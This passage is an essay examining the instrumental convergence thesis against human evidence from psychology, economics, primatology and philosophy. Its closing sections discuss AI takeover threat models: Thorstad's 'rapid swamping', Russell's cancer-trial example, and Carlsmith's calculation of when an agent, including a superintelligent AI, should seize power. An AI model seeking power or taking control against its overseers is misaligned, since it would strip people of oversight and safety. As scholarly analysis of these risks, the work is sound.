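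Whether someone who renounces wealth is an exception to the thesis depends on her motives. She is an exception if her final goal forbids wealth, but not if she gave it up to win trusted companions, who are also a means to many different goals. Private conduct can help to tell these cases apart, because someone who renounces wealth strategically has little reason to keep a difficult vow when nobody could find out. For example, a monk who throws away a coin when no one is watching, without noting where it landed, probably isn't acting strategically.

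### How far the exceptions reach

Sincere ascetics are compatible with the instrumental convergence thesis, which covers a wide range of final goals but not necessarily all of them. They do refute the stronger claim that any intelligent person has reason to gather wealth, whatever she wants. How much they count against the thesis itself depends on how common ascetic goals are and whether people who have them keep them under pressure.

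People who own nothing and live on gifts have to be a minority, because others must produce what they are given. Buddhist monks, for example, can live without money because other people grow rice. The rarity of such renouncers may therefore reflect how they get their food more than how appealing their goals are. Any number of people could be humble or have goals that are soon satisfied, and the survey in which most people named a modest sum for their ideal life suggests that fairly limited wants are common. But most of those people still wanted more than they had.

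Jain and Buddhist monks have passed on their vows of renunciation for more than two thousand years, although they have no children to inherit them. Lay supporters helped them do this, and in many places so did communities that owned land. Orders that owned no property, like the Franciscans, had to rely on someone else to hold it for them. The need for resources has therefore changed who holds the wealth more than it has changed what individual monks want. This is roughly what the usefulness claim would lead us to expect of any group that tries to last.

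That history concerns agents who are weak and depend on others. A far more powerful agent that wanted to own nothing would face less pressure to compromise. Bostrom accepts that someone might deliberately build a machine with such values, but he says we cannot assume that a superintelligence would share human ideals such as the "renunciation of material acquisitiveness." Under his orthogonality thesis, a machine could just as well want to calculate the digits of pi, and resources would help it do so.

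## Planning or evolved drives

People who accept money rarely have to explain why, whereas a monk who refuses it can usually say what he hopes to gain by refusing. Those who accept it could be acting on either a plan or an evolved drive, and the reason premise requires that they act on a plan at least much of the time.

Four tests could help to separate planning from evolved drives: whether people stop seeking a means once it is useless to them, once they have enough of it, once they have a substitute, and once they have little time left. The evidence so far mainly concerns the first two tests, and it is mixed. Players in a bargaining game refused information that would have hurt them, as planners should, but other people paid for choices that could not benefit them or kept earning chocolate they could not eat. Old people provide evidence on the other two tests, because they have less time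 left and some have good insurance, which can substitute for savings.

### Choosing company when time is short

A new acquaintance may one day mention a job opening, recommend a doctor or explain how a city works, while an old friend mostly offers company now. Someone who wants to meet people for such future benefits should therefore lose interest in strangers as she has less time left.

Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of time on social preferences*, compared whom older and younger people in the United States and Hong Kong chose to spend time with. In both places, older people preferred familiar company and younger people did not. Participants also chose after imagining that they had much more time. In one exercise, older people imagined their doctor phoning about a medical advance that would almost certainly let them live far longer than they expected. They then chose much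 as younger people did.

The shift also happens in the other direction. Younger people who imagine that they will soon move away choose to spend time with people they are close to. Carstensen writes in *The Influence of a Sense of Time on Human Development* that illness and war have a similar effect. The review *Understanding and Addressing Older Adults’ Loneliness* reports that younger adults with chronic illnesses also put emotional goals ahead of learning.

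The imagined phone call about a medical advance is the most informative part of this research because it changed only how much time people thought they had. If interest in meeting new people faded because the body aged, a story would not bring it back. Our ancestors also grew old, moved and fell ill, so selection could have produced a tendency to turn to family when life seems short. But a tendency that responds to medical news must respond to beliefs about the future, and so it does much of what a planner does. A more serious weakness of the research is that people were choosing imaginary company, and some may have guessed what answer was expected.

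Two experiments in *Time Perspective and Social Preference in Older and Younger Adults* (Segerstrom, Geiger and colleagues, 2016) suggest that the shift towards close companions takes effort. Thinking that their time was limited made people lean more towards close companions and away from knowledgeable ones, but not if they were already tired from exercising self-control. In the second experiment, tired younger adults preferred close companions however much time they imagined having. This is roughly what we would expect if people have to think about their future to act on it, since an automatic switch should work just as well when they are tired.

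Socioemotional selectivity theory holds that people's goals move from learning and exploring towards emotional meaning as their time runs out. *Future Time Perspective, Priority of Social Goals, and Friend Networks* (Bae, Jeon and Walker, 2022) notes that many studies of the theory do not report consistent results. The theory also holds that this shift explains why older people tend to feel better than younger ones. But *Revisiting the Role of Perceived Time Horizons in Socioemotional Selectivity Theory* (Chu and Carstensen, 2022) acknowledges several studies in which people who saw their future as limited were no happier than others, and some in which they were less happy. These studies are a problem for the claim that the shift makes people feel better, but less of a problem for the claim that the shift happens, because someone can sensibly choose her sister over a stranger and still be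 sad that she has little time left.

The same pattern appears at work. The review *Future Time Perspective in the Work Context* found that instrumental motives decline with age because older workers see their future as less open. Old people seem to lose interest in some means with distant benefits but still be willing to wait for a definite reward. *Discounting of delayed rewards across the life span* (1999) found that people discount delayed rewards less as they get older. The participants seem to have included children, so some of this trend may only reflect growing up, but it gives no sign that old people are impatient.

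### Savings that last into old age

The pursuit of money, unlike that of new acquaintances, doesn't seem to fade as people have less time left to benefit from it. Economists' standard model predicts that people will save while they work and spend their savings in retirement, yet according to NBER's *Differential Mortality, Uncertain Medical Expenditures, and the Savings Decisions of the Elderly*, many old people keep large savings until very late in life. They may be like the old man with no heirs who goes without a comfortable chair to save money.

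De Nardi, French and Jones (2010), in *Why do the Elderly Save?*, offer a more practical explanation. They modelled retired single people who do not know how long they will live or how much medical care they will need, and who may want to leave money to others. They then fitted the model to the savings of older Americans. In the fitted model, the risk of living long and needing expensive care was a key reason many people with higher incomes saved, since their out-of-pocket medical bills rise quickly with age.

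De Nardi, French and colleagues found in *Medical Spending of the US Elderly* that medical expenses more than double between the ages of 70 and 90. They also found that the tenth of people who spend the most account for 52% of the total in a given year, so their average spending is nearly ten times everyone else's. Anyone could end up in that tenth, so an 85-year-old with no heirs could sensibly keep a large sum that she will probably never use. Earlier studies also considered medical risk but predicted that people would run down their savings much faster after 70 than they do. One difference is that De Nardi and colleagues let life expectancy and medical costs vary from person to person.

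Their results also bear on the test about substitutes. Medicaid, the public programme that pays for poor Americans' medical care, can replace savings as protection against large bills. In the model, programmes of this kind make it reasonable for the poorest old people to hold few assets. We would expect this of planners, but it is weak evidence that the poorest are planning, because many of them presumably never earned enough to save much, with or without Medicaid.

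Medical costs do not fully explain why retired people save. De Nardi, French and colleagues report in *Why Do Couples and Singles Save During Retirement?* that the savings of retired single people tend to fall with age, while those of couples tend to rise. In a related paper, De Nardi and colleagues estimate that medical bills are the bigger reason to save in most households, but that couples and the rich, who together own most of the wealth, save more for their heirs. Someone who wants her grandchildren to have money has a goal that outlasts her, so saving until she dies can be part of a good plan.

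But economists infer the wish to leave bequests largely from people holding on to their money. If an old man can't bear to part with his savings, his heirs will inherit just as if he had saved for their sake. A model that allows only for medical costs and bequests would probably attribute his saving to a wish to leave a bequest. The estimates for couples suggest that many people do mean to give, because some of the money goes to other heirs when the first spouse dies, although the survivor could have kept it all. Someone who only wanted to hold on to money would have no reason to arrange this.

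### A pull too new to have evolved

The tests are most informative about things our ancestors never encountered, and money is the clearest case. Lea and Webley think it is too recent for people to have evolved a drive for money itself. Its appeal must therefore either be learned by each person or come from older motives.

Experiments with monkeys can show how much of that appeal an animal can learn from scratch. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught captive capuchin monkeys to exchange small aluminium discs for food. A monkey received 12 discs at the start of a session. Two experimenters each held out an empty hand and a dish of food, and the monkey could give a disc to either one.

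Chen and colleagues tested how three monkeys responded to prices. Once each monkey had settled into a routine of buying apple and one other treat, the researchers gave it two pieces of apple per disc instead of one. They also cut its budget to nine or ten discs, so that it could still afford roughly what it had been buying. Two monkeys shifted their spending towards apple, one from 47% of its discs to 69% and the other from 42% to 64%. The third still spent half its discs on apple, perhaps because it wasn't paying attention to prices.

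Capuchins learned to treat worthless discs as a means to food, although their ancestors never used coins. This makes it easier to believe that people could learn to want money without any special drive for it. But spending money sensibly, such as by buying more apples when they are cheap, doesn't show that people are planning. In earlier experiments that Chen and colleagues review, rats and pigeons with a limited number of lever presses also responded sensibly to changes in price, and even some kinds of random behaviour would look rational in a test with only one price change.

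The capuchins also brought a preference of their own to the new situation. They seem to have disliked seeing food taken away more than they liked receiving a bonus. In a second experiment, with five monkeys, one experimenter showed a single piece of apple and half the time added another. The other showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both gave one or two pieces with equal chances, but the monkeys traded with the first experimenter 71% of the time. When both always gave one piece, with the second experimenter removing a piece each time, they chose the first 79% of the time. The framing mattered less than the amount of food, since they had chosen the experimenter who showed two pieces 87% of the time when that brought them more apple on average.

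Chen and colleagues think this loss aversion may be innate, because the monkeys had no experience of trading from which to learn it. But capuchins and humans are only distant relatives, and the study was very small. If people did inherit the same tendency, it would help explain why players in Shin and Ariely's game paid to stop useless doors from disappearing. Doors on a computer screen and aluminium discs are both new in evolutionary terms, but an old aversion could have affected how the players and monkeys used them.

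A means can also help an animal resist its impulses. Monkeys and apes usually fail when they must reach for the smaller of two treats to receive the larger, because they cannot stop themselves from reaching for the larger one. The capuchins in Chen and colleagues' study had no trouble trading a disc with whoever displayed less food when that was the better deal. Using a disc seems to have made it easier for them to see what they really wanted, whereas the medium in Hsee's study made this harder for students.

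The experiment did not test whether the discs became attractive in themselves. Each session ended when a monkey had spent its whole budget, so the monkeys had no chance to save. To find out whether monkeys can become misers, researchers could stop exchanging the discs and see whether the animals still collected them.

Money might get its appeal from an older motive, such as a liking for influence over what happens next. AI researchers measure an agent's influence over its own future states as *empowerment*, which is greater when the agent's actions can lead to more distinct outcomes. An agent that maximizes empowerment keeps its options open even if it has no other goal.

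In simulations, such agents have learned to balance a pole on a moving cart without being told that this was the task. A person with a similar drive would want money as soon as she understood it, even if none of her ancestors had ever seen a coin, because money would let her make more things happen. She might also pay for the right to choose between two lotteries she likes equally, as many of Freundt and colleagues' participants did.

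This possibility weakens the test of novelty. Natural selection could have given people a drive broad enough to make them pursue anything that increases their influence, including things too recent to have shaped human evolution, such as insurance policies and banknotes.

### What status brought to men's ancestors

An evolved drive for status is more plausible if status helped people have children. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combines 288 results from 46 studies. It counts physical strength, hunting ability, wealth and political influence as measures or sources of status. Its measures of reproductive success include how many wives a man had, how many children he fathered and how many of them survived. It excludes industrial societies because contraception and modern medicine would obscure the link.

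Men with higher status did better. The average strength of the association was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no link and small values can be read as ordinary correlations. It hardly depended on how people got their food:

| Group | Strength of the association | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 0.18 | 64 |
| Gardeners without ploughs | 0.17 | 108 |
| Farmers | 0.18 | 101 |
| Herders | 0.29 | 15 |
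| Other primates (male rank and mating success) | 0.80 | 53 |

The figure for herders is higher, but it rests on only 15 results and does not differ significantly from the others. Among foragers, men in societies that mock boasters and have no chiefs seem to benefit from status about as much as men in farming villages do. This result matters most here, because selection could hardly have favoured a desire for status during most of human history if status had brought hunters and gatherers no benefit.

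Status also seems to have helped men have more children through other means that are useful for many goals, such as allies. Among the Tsimane, an Amazonian people in Bolivia, high-status men had more surviving children partly because they married younger wives and partly because they could recruit allies, according to UC Santa Barbara. *Polygyny without wealth* found that BaYaka men in central Africa with several wives had more living children, and that popularity in a gift-giving game predicted which men had several wives.

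Evidence that status helped men's ancestors reproduce does not show why a man seeks status now. Suppose a Tsimane man speaks at village meetings because he wants the government to build a school. He may gain influence, marry well and have many children, and his case would count as evidence in von Rueden and Jaeggi's analysis even though he planned every step. Selection could also have favoured the planning ability that led him to the meetings, in which case he would need no drive for status. Von Rueden and Jaeggi accordingly describe their result only as consistent with an evolved basis for status-seeking.

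The correlation of 0.19 is also modest. Status statistically accounts for just under 4% of the differences in men's reproductive success, and good health could produce some of that by making men both stronger and more fertile. Selection can act on small advantages over many generations, so a weak correlation does not rule out an evolved drive. But the study covers only men, and women care about status too. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that women may pursue it for different reasons, perhaps more for the support of a few close allies than for a high position in the whole community.

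The best sign that people want status apart from its ancestral purpose, reproduction, comes from societies where the two conflict. Von Rueden and Jaeggi mention that parents who invest in status may have fewer children where those children's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth. A lawyer who postpones a family for ten years to become a partner in her firm is not trying to maximize the number of her descendants. She may want the respect for itself, or she may want the salary to buy a house for her mother, and we can't tell which from the size of her family.

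### A plan that runs on pride

Planning and drives may also work together in a single act. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, proposes that people carry out most long-term plans because doing so feels good immediately. He thinks the brain has a built-in source of reward that he calls Approval Reward. It makes a person feel good when she and someone else are paying attention to each other and the other person seems pleased. The feeling extends to people who aren't there, so imagining a friend's admiration is rewarding too.

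Byrnes applies this to someone who saves for three months to buy a car. He thinks the saver is probably enjoying himself from the first month, because he is proud of the plan and tells his friends about it, or at least imagines telling them, even though he seems to be accepting discomfort now for a benefit later. Similarly, an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class in order to become a doctor in 15 years can't be motivated by remembering the pleasure of being a doctor. Something else must motivate him now, and Byrnes thinks it is almost always approval.

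Byrnes supports this mainly with everyday examples and with his own earlier theory of the brain, in which the cells responsible are still hypothetical. His most interesting example is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. He says that most people who hear of someone doing this assume the person really wants the perks, because they find it hard to believe that anyone would follow an unadmired plan purely for its results. He adds that the practice became more common in the last decade, probably because a community that admires it had formed. This suggests that approval influences which plans people adopt, though people may also have joined the community because they already liked the plan.

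Even if Byrnes is right, Kofi is still planning in an important sense. If his aunt gave him a car in the second month, his friends would not admire him for saving for another, and he would probably stop. He would then pass the test of uselessness, even though a drive supplied all his motivation. His pride depends on the plan because he and his friends understand what the savings are for.

The choices that win approval are still not always useful. Kofi's friends might admire an expensive watch that he has no use for, or laugh at him for taking a dull evening course that would double his pay. If he buys the watch and drops the course, he is acting on a drive for approval instead of a plan. Experiments that compare what people do in private and in public might show how often this happens, but people who are alone may still act with an imagined audience in mind.

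Byrnes also uses approval to explain why people seldom try to preserve their present goals, which Bostrom expected capable agents to do. He thinks we judge which desires we ought to have mostly by what our friends and idols would admire. If they admire people who change their minds, we have little reason to protect our current goals. A planner that wasn't influenced by approval would try to keep its goals.

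He therefore expects advanced machines to fit the instrumental convergence thesis better than people do, unless somebody designs them otherwise. LeCun doubted the thesis partly because machines would lack the drives that make some animals seek dominance. Byrnes worries that they would also lack the drive that makes most people kind, proud of following rules and unwilling to exploit others. If both are right about people, some of our drives push us towards generic means and others hold us back, so we could pursue those means more or less than a pure planner would.

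### Convergence through natural selection

The best defence of the human evidence accepts that much of it comes from evolved drives, and then asks why selection favoured drives for these things in particular. Suppose that drought, feuds and illness were equally common troubles for our ancestors, and that the numbers below show how much different appetites helped someone to survive and raise children in each:

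| Appetite | Drought | Feud | Illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing food | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Practising with weapons | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Making friends | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how selection could favour an appetite for friends. Storing food is better in a drought and weapons are better in a feud, but friends help whatever happens. A longer menu is valuable for the same reason to a diner who does not know what mood she will be in, but selection does not require anyone to reason this way. People who liked company would have left more descendants on average.

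Drives that did not depend on planning would also have had an advantage in evolution, because the benefits of friends, knowledge and reputation usually arrive late. Tooby and Cosmides pointed out that it is too late to start looking for a devoted friend once one is ill. Ancestors who had to work this out for themselves might often have failed. Chen and colleagues cite theorists who model preferences as incentives that natural selection gives an organism because it cannot make the organism pursue fitness directly. On this view, the enjoyment of company rewards each step towards a distant benefit.

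If this account is right, human drives are an example of convergence through natural selection. Selection has no foresight, but it would have favored several of the means that Bostrom expected intelligent agents to choose, and for the same reason: they help in many different circumstances. LeCun's distinction between drives and instrumental goals would then be accurate for each person but misleading about how the drives evolved.

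This supports the usefulness claim more than it first seems to. Reproduction is one end, but it involves many tasks, such as feeding a child, surviving a fever, winning a quarrel and finding a partner. If friends helped with all of these, they would also help someone who cared about only one of them. For example, a doctor whose single aim is to keep her patients alive benefits from colleagues who will come when she calls. But the range of tasks is narrow, since they all belong to animals that have bodies, children and rivals. They provide little evidence about whether friends would be useful to an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi.

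The support for the pursuit claim is weaker. A planner who faced our ancestors' problems and understood them well enough would have had reasons to want roughly what selection led our ancestors to want, so the drives are indirect evidence about what a planner would choose in that situation. However, the strength of a drive reflects what was useful to our ancestors on average, while a planner's interest should depend on what is useful now. A planner might therefore seek much less money, power and knowledge than people do, or much more, and we can't tell which from the drives alone.

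Human evidence about planning itself has to come from cases where people behave differently from how an inherited appetite would make them behave. The older people who became interested in new company after imagining a call from the doctor are one such case. People who care unusually little about approval might be another. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths, and people who are exceptionally ready to act on their own plans, behave somewhat more like the agents in the theory. Researchers could compare these people with others of similar intelligence and goals to see whether they still seek money, influence and allies, and whether they more readily give up those that no longer serve a purpose.

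## Many final goals in one person

Comparing people with similar goals is difficult because few people keep their goals in a fixed order. A man may want a quiet life on Sunday and a promotion on Monday, yet still go to work every day and save something every month. His steady interest in money is puzzling if his reasons for wanting it keep changing.

### Three wishes in a circle

Greta wants to play the piano well, to keep a garden and to know Lisbon, each for its own sake. Each would cost her 1,000. She prefers the piano to the garden, the garden to Lisbon, and Lisbon to the piano. So if she could have only one, she would prefer another to whichever she picked.

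Greta would still rather have any one of her wishes than none. With 1,000 she can have whichever she wants most when she spends it. With 3,000 she can have all three, and their order no longer matters. She therefore has a steady desire for money even though her ends are not steady, and someone who saw only her bank statements might think she had one fixed goal. Kreps's diner wanted a longer menu because she did not know her future tastes, but Greta has a similar reason to want money even if she knows exactly how she would choose between any two of her wishes.

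Her muddle may even give her more reason to hold money than a clear-headed person has. If she spends 500 on piano lessons and a friend then reminds her of Lisbon, she will no longer have the 500 that would have paid half the cost of getting there. Someone who only wanted to play the piano would lose nothing by paying for the lessons now.

The model works because all three of Greta's wishes cost money. Suppose that instead of a garden she wanted to own almost nothing, as a Jain nun does. Money would then help with two of her goals and work against the third, and her interest in it would come and go with her mood. So a person's conflicting goals support the steady pursuit of a means only when it serves all of them.

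### What a trader could take from her

Suppose Greta has already paid for the piano, and a trader offers to swap it for the trip to Lisbon if she pays him 1. She prefers Lisbon, so she accepts. He then offers to swap Lisbon for the garden, and the garden for the piano, each for another 1. She accepts both offers and ends up with the piano she started with, but 3 poorer. If she had 1,000 in savings and never learned, he could do this 333 times and leave her with 1.

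Economists and philosophers call this a money pump. Omohundro's traveller, who keeps circling between Memphis, New York and Chicago, loses time and energy in the same way. Such losses can occur without anyone setting out to cheat the person. For example, a student who switches from law to nursing to teaching and back to law may pay a fee each time.

A little foresight would protect Greta from most of the loss. Suppose she knows that the trader will make three offers and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can see that if she held the garden, she would pay to get the piano back. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean giving up Lisbon for the piano and paying 2 more, which she doesn't want, so she refuses. She accepts only the first offer and ends up with Lisbon, having paid 1 for something she prefers to what she had. Her preferences are still circular, but planning ahead stops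 her from paying to end up where she started.

### How consistent people's choices are

People who care about several things are not necessarily like Greta. A family might spend money on a chapel, football and piano lessons in sensible proportions every year, and one consistent ranking of its options could explain everything it buys. Economists can test whether such a ranking exists without knowing what it is.

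Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test on 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts in 25 problems, and the exchange rate between the accounts varied from problem to problem. A computer then picked one problem and one of its two accounts at random, and the person received €0.25 for each point in that account.

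Suppose that in one problem, Joost can put 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or any mixture in which each point in the second replaces two in the first. He chooses 20 in the first account and 40 in the second. In another problem the rate is reversed, and he chooses 40 in the first and 20 in the second. But in each problem, he could have chosen the combination he picked in the other and had a fifth of his budget left over. He seems to prefer each combination to the other, so no consistent ranking fits both choices.

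Choi and colleagues gave each person an efficiency index, the fraction of each budget left after shrinking all the budgets just enough to remove the contradictions. Joost would score 0.80, and someone whose choices never conflicted would score 1. The average was 0.881. In an earlier laboratory experiment, 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 problems, which is a stricter test. In a different experiment, described in *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, simulated people who chose at random averaged only 0.60 on the same index. So most people choose much more consistently than chance, but they do contradict themselves.

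A trader could also exploit Joost. Each combination costs 100 in the problem where he chose it but only 80 in the other, so a trader who could buy at the lower price and sell to him at the higher one would make 20 each time. Some researchers measure inconsistency with a "money pump index", which *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency* lists among the alternatives to the efficiency index.

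A person can score high without having sensible goals. Someone who always put every point in the first account would score 1, even though in about half the problems he could have had more points, with the same chance of winning them, by using the second. To catch such errors, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each choice with the accounts swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. Only 29 people nearly always put everything in the same account, so most of the fall probably came from milder errors, such as Joost's habit of putting more points in the account where they cost more.

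People who were more consistent also tended to be richer. Choi and colleagues found that households had 15% to 19% more wealth than others with similar income, education and structure when the person most involved in their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency. The published version (2014) reports the same figures. Controlling for the household's income in earlier years weakened the link only slightly. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. The direction of the effect is uncertain, however, since people with more money may have had more practice at this sort of problem. The link was also less precise when they measured wealth in euros rather than proportionally.

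If Choi and colleagues are right, their result fits the idea that disorder wastes a person's means, though mostly through many small mistakes rather than through trading in circles. But both accounts in their experiment paid out money, so the test can show that people handle a generic means coherently without showing that their final goals are in order. A man torn between his career and his children could still divide points perfectly consistently. A low score is also hard to interpret, because Choi and colleagues mention slips with the mouse, simple rules that save effort, and mental accounting as possible causes. One session also can't show whether the same person would score as well a year later.

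Household spending is closer to what people want for its own sake. *Gorman revisited* found that the spending of 326 out of 342 households (95%) fitted a consistent preference ranking of a particular mathematical form, while the other 16 fitted no well-behaved ranking. This probably overstates how consistent households are, because real spending is often an easy test. If a household gets much richer every year, it buys things it could not have afforded before, so its new purchases cannot contradict its old ones.

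### Rawls's primary goods

Greta would spend money differently for each of her wishes, but having some would help with all of them. The American philosopher John Rawls relied on a similar overlap between different people's aims in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of a just society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, their talents and what they will value in life. They can still choose because Rawls assumed that they would all want more rather than less of certain "primary goods". These include rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. He thought these goods were normally useful whatever a person's plan of life, so they are generic means.

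Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, points out that everyone behind Rawls's veil has the same information and interests, so one person picked at random could choose for everybody. This is fair only if primary goods are neutral between the different things people will turn out to want, as well as useful. Kis argues that they are not neutral, and that three attempts to defend their neutrality fail.

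Adina Schwartz raised a related objection in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). According to Piper's *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Schwartz argued that assuming everyone wants more primary goods would help produce a society based on wanting more wealth, which would be unacceptable to someone who discovered she was a socialist. Thomas Nagel similarly argued that primary goods favour individualistic ways of life over those that depend on relationships between people.

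Suppose Olga's final goal is to live among neighbours who share tools and help one another with the harvest. Some extra money would let her buy seed or mend the shared tractor. But if everyone in the village became much richer, her neighbours might buy their own tractors and stop asking for help. She could not buy back what she lost, because she wants neighbours who share, not people she pays to act like them. So money can be useful to Olga even if a society in which everyone pursues it works against her goal.

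Her case is a serious problem for Rawls and a smaller one for the instrumental convergence thesis. Suppose the same extra sum of money raised one person's chance of reaching her goal from 40% to 80%, and another's from 40% to 45%. The money would be useful to both, as the usefulness claim requires, but hardly neutral between them. The thesis requires only that more money help with a wide range of goals, and a socialist party can use funds, members and information like any other party. Schwartz's objection does limit the thesis in one way, because what helps each agent separately may not help them if they all pursue it.

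Primary goods are also not independent evidence that people want the same means, because Rawls assumed this agreement without testing it. In lectures published in 1980, he revised his account so that it clearly depended on a particular conception of persons and their higher interests rather than purely on psychology. His critics may also have expected too much of the original idea. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, distinguishes three versions of the charge that liberal states favour individualistic ways of life. He argues that each misinterprets liberal theory, but accepts that the critics raise important questions about culture and society that both sides had ignored.

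### Why someone who wants money would not rob a bank

Greta's goals all give her reason to get money, but a person's goals can also conflict over how to get it. Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples, but says he would not abandon them even for a large gain.

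We can model his point with invented numbers. Robbing a bank would score 10 for Hugo's comfort, 6 for his daughter's education, −8 for fairness and −12 for the welfare of the people in the bank. The total is −4, so he should not do it. A pay rise of the same size would score 16, because it hurts nobody. If he cared only about comfort, he would want both. His daughter's education gives him another use for the money, but fairness and the welfare of others give him reasons not to steal it.

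Having more goals does not always make people more restrained. Suppose Hugo also wants to repair his church's roof, and the stolen money would be worth 5 for that. The total is now 1, so he should rob the bank. His decision depends on how much weight he gives to the people he would harm, and whether he allows anything to outweigh it. Many people seem to rule out robbery entirely, in which case adding more goals like the roof would not change their minds.

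Thorstad applies similar reasoning to machines. He describes "rapid swamping" as one way a badly designed agent could be dangerous: the agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He thinks defenders of the extreme pursuit claim still have to show that we are likely to build such agents. Showing that an agent's goals were slightly wrong would not be enough, since even a system that valued green tea a little too much would count as misaligned.

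Thorstad illustrates this with Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible. The machine gives every human being tumours, because that is the fastest way to run its trials. Thorstad put the plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model he described as far from the best available, and it rejected the plan because of the suffering it would cause. This is some evidence that a machine can recognize goals nobody mentioned in its instructions. It is much weaker evidence that those goals would govern the actions of a far more capable agent, because a system can correctly say how to resolve a conflict between goals without acting that way.

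### When taking power would pay

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad criticizes, accepts that an agent with some reason to want power won't necessarily seek it. In an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he admits that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. He now compares the agent's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. Which one it should choose depends on what it would gain from power, what it would have to do to seize it, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be without trying.

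His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and then live abroad under another name. Suppose that keeping her job is worth 60 to her, life on the run with the money is worth 80, failure is worth 10, and she counts the dishonesty as a loss of 15. If p is her chance of success, then:

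value of stealing = p × (80 − 15) + (1 − p) × 10

Changing one thing at a time shows how much depends on her circumstances:

| Her situation | Value of stealing | Value of her job | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of success | 37.5 | 60 | Keep the job |
| 95% chance of success | 62.25 | 60 | Steal |
| 95% chance, but the dishonesty counts as a loss of 30 | 48 | 60 | Keep the job |
| Even chance, but she dislikes her job | 37.5 | 30 | Steal |

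In the first two rows her motives are the same. With these numbers, she should steal whenever her chance of success is above about 91%. Someone who had for years seen her turn down risky opportunities to steal would have learned little about whether she would take a safe one.

Carlsmith's extreme case is an agent that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. It would have little to fear from failure. If its scruples ruled out some routes, such as lying, it could probably find another that they allowed. Even a slight benefit from power might then be reason enough to seize it. Carlsmith worries that a superintelligent AI might end up in this position, but he thinks we should try to prevent that and may well succeed. He finds it much less clear that seizing power would be worthwhile for an agent without such an overwhelming advantage.

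This answers part of Thorstad's argument well. If Hugo objects only to threatening bank staff, a way of stealing that threatened nobody would remove his objection. But Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare, and taking control of everyone would conflict with both, however gently he did it. In Carlsmith's terms, the result would be worth less to such a person, and making it easier to achieve would not help much. So easy opportunities are most dangerous with agents who object only to certain methods and not to the result.

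Carlsmith also requires that an agent not abandon its plan for some other priority. Greta could meet this requirement when saving money, since all three of her wishes give her a reason to continue. She would find it harder to spend years plotting to take over a piano company, because that would serve only one of her wishes. Conflicting goals may therefore greatly disrupt a person's long campaign for power while having little effect on a modest pursuit of money.

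Carlsmith notes that societies discourage crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. This makes people's honesty hard to interpret, because most people who have never robbed a bank would also expect the police to catch them. Thorstad sets aside the risk of being caught by supposing that he could get away with it, but he is reporting what he thinks he would do. The experiment in which Hadza foragers divided food tokens in private comes closer to a test. Some people who already had more gave tokens away, while others took even more.
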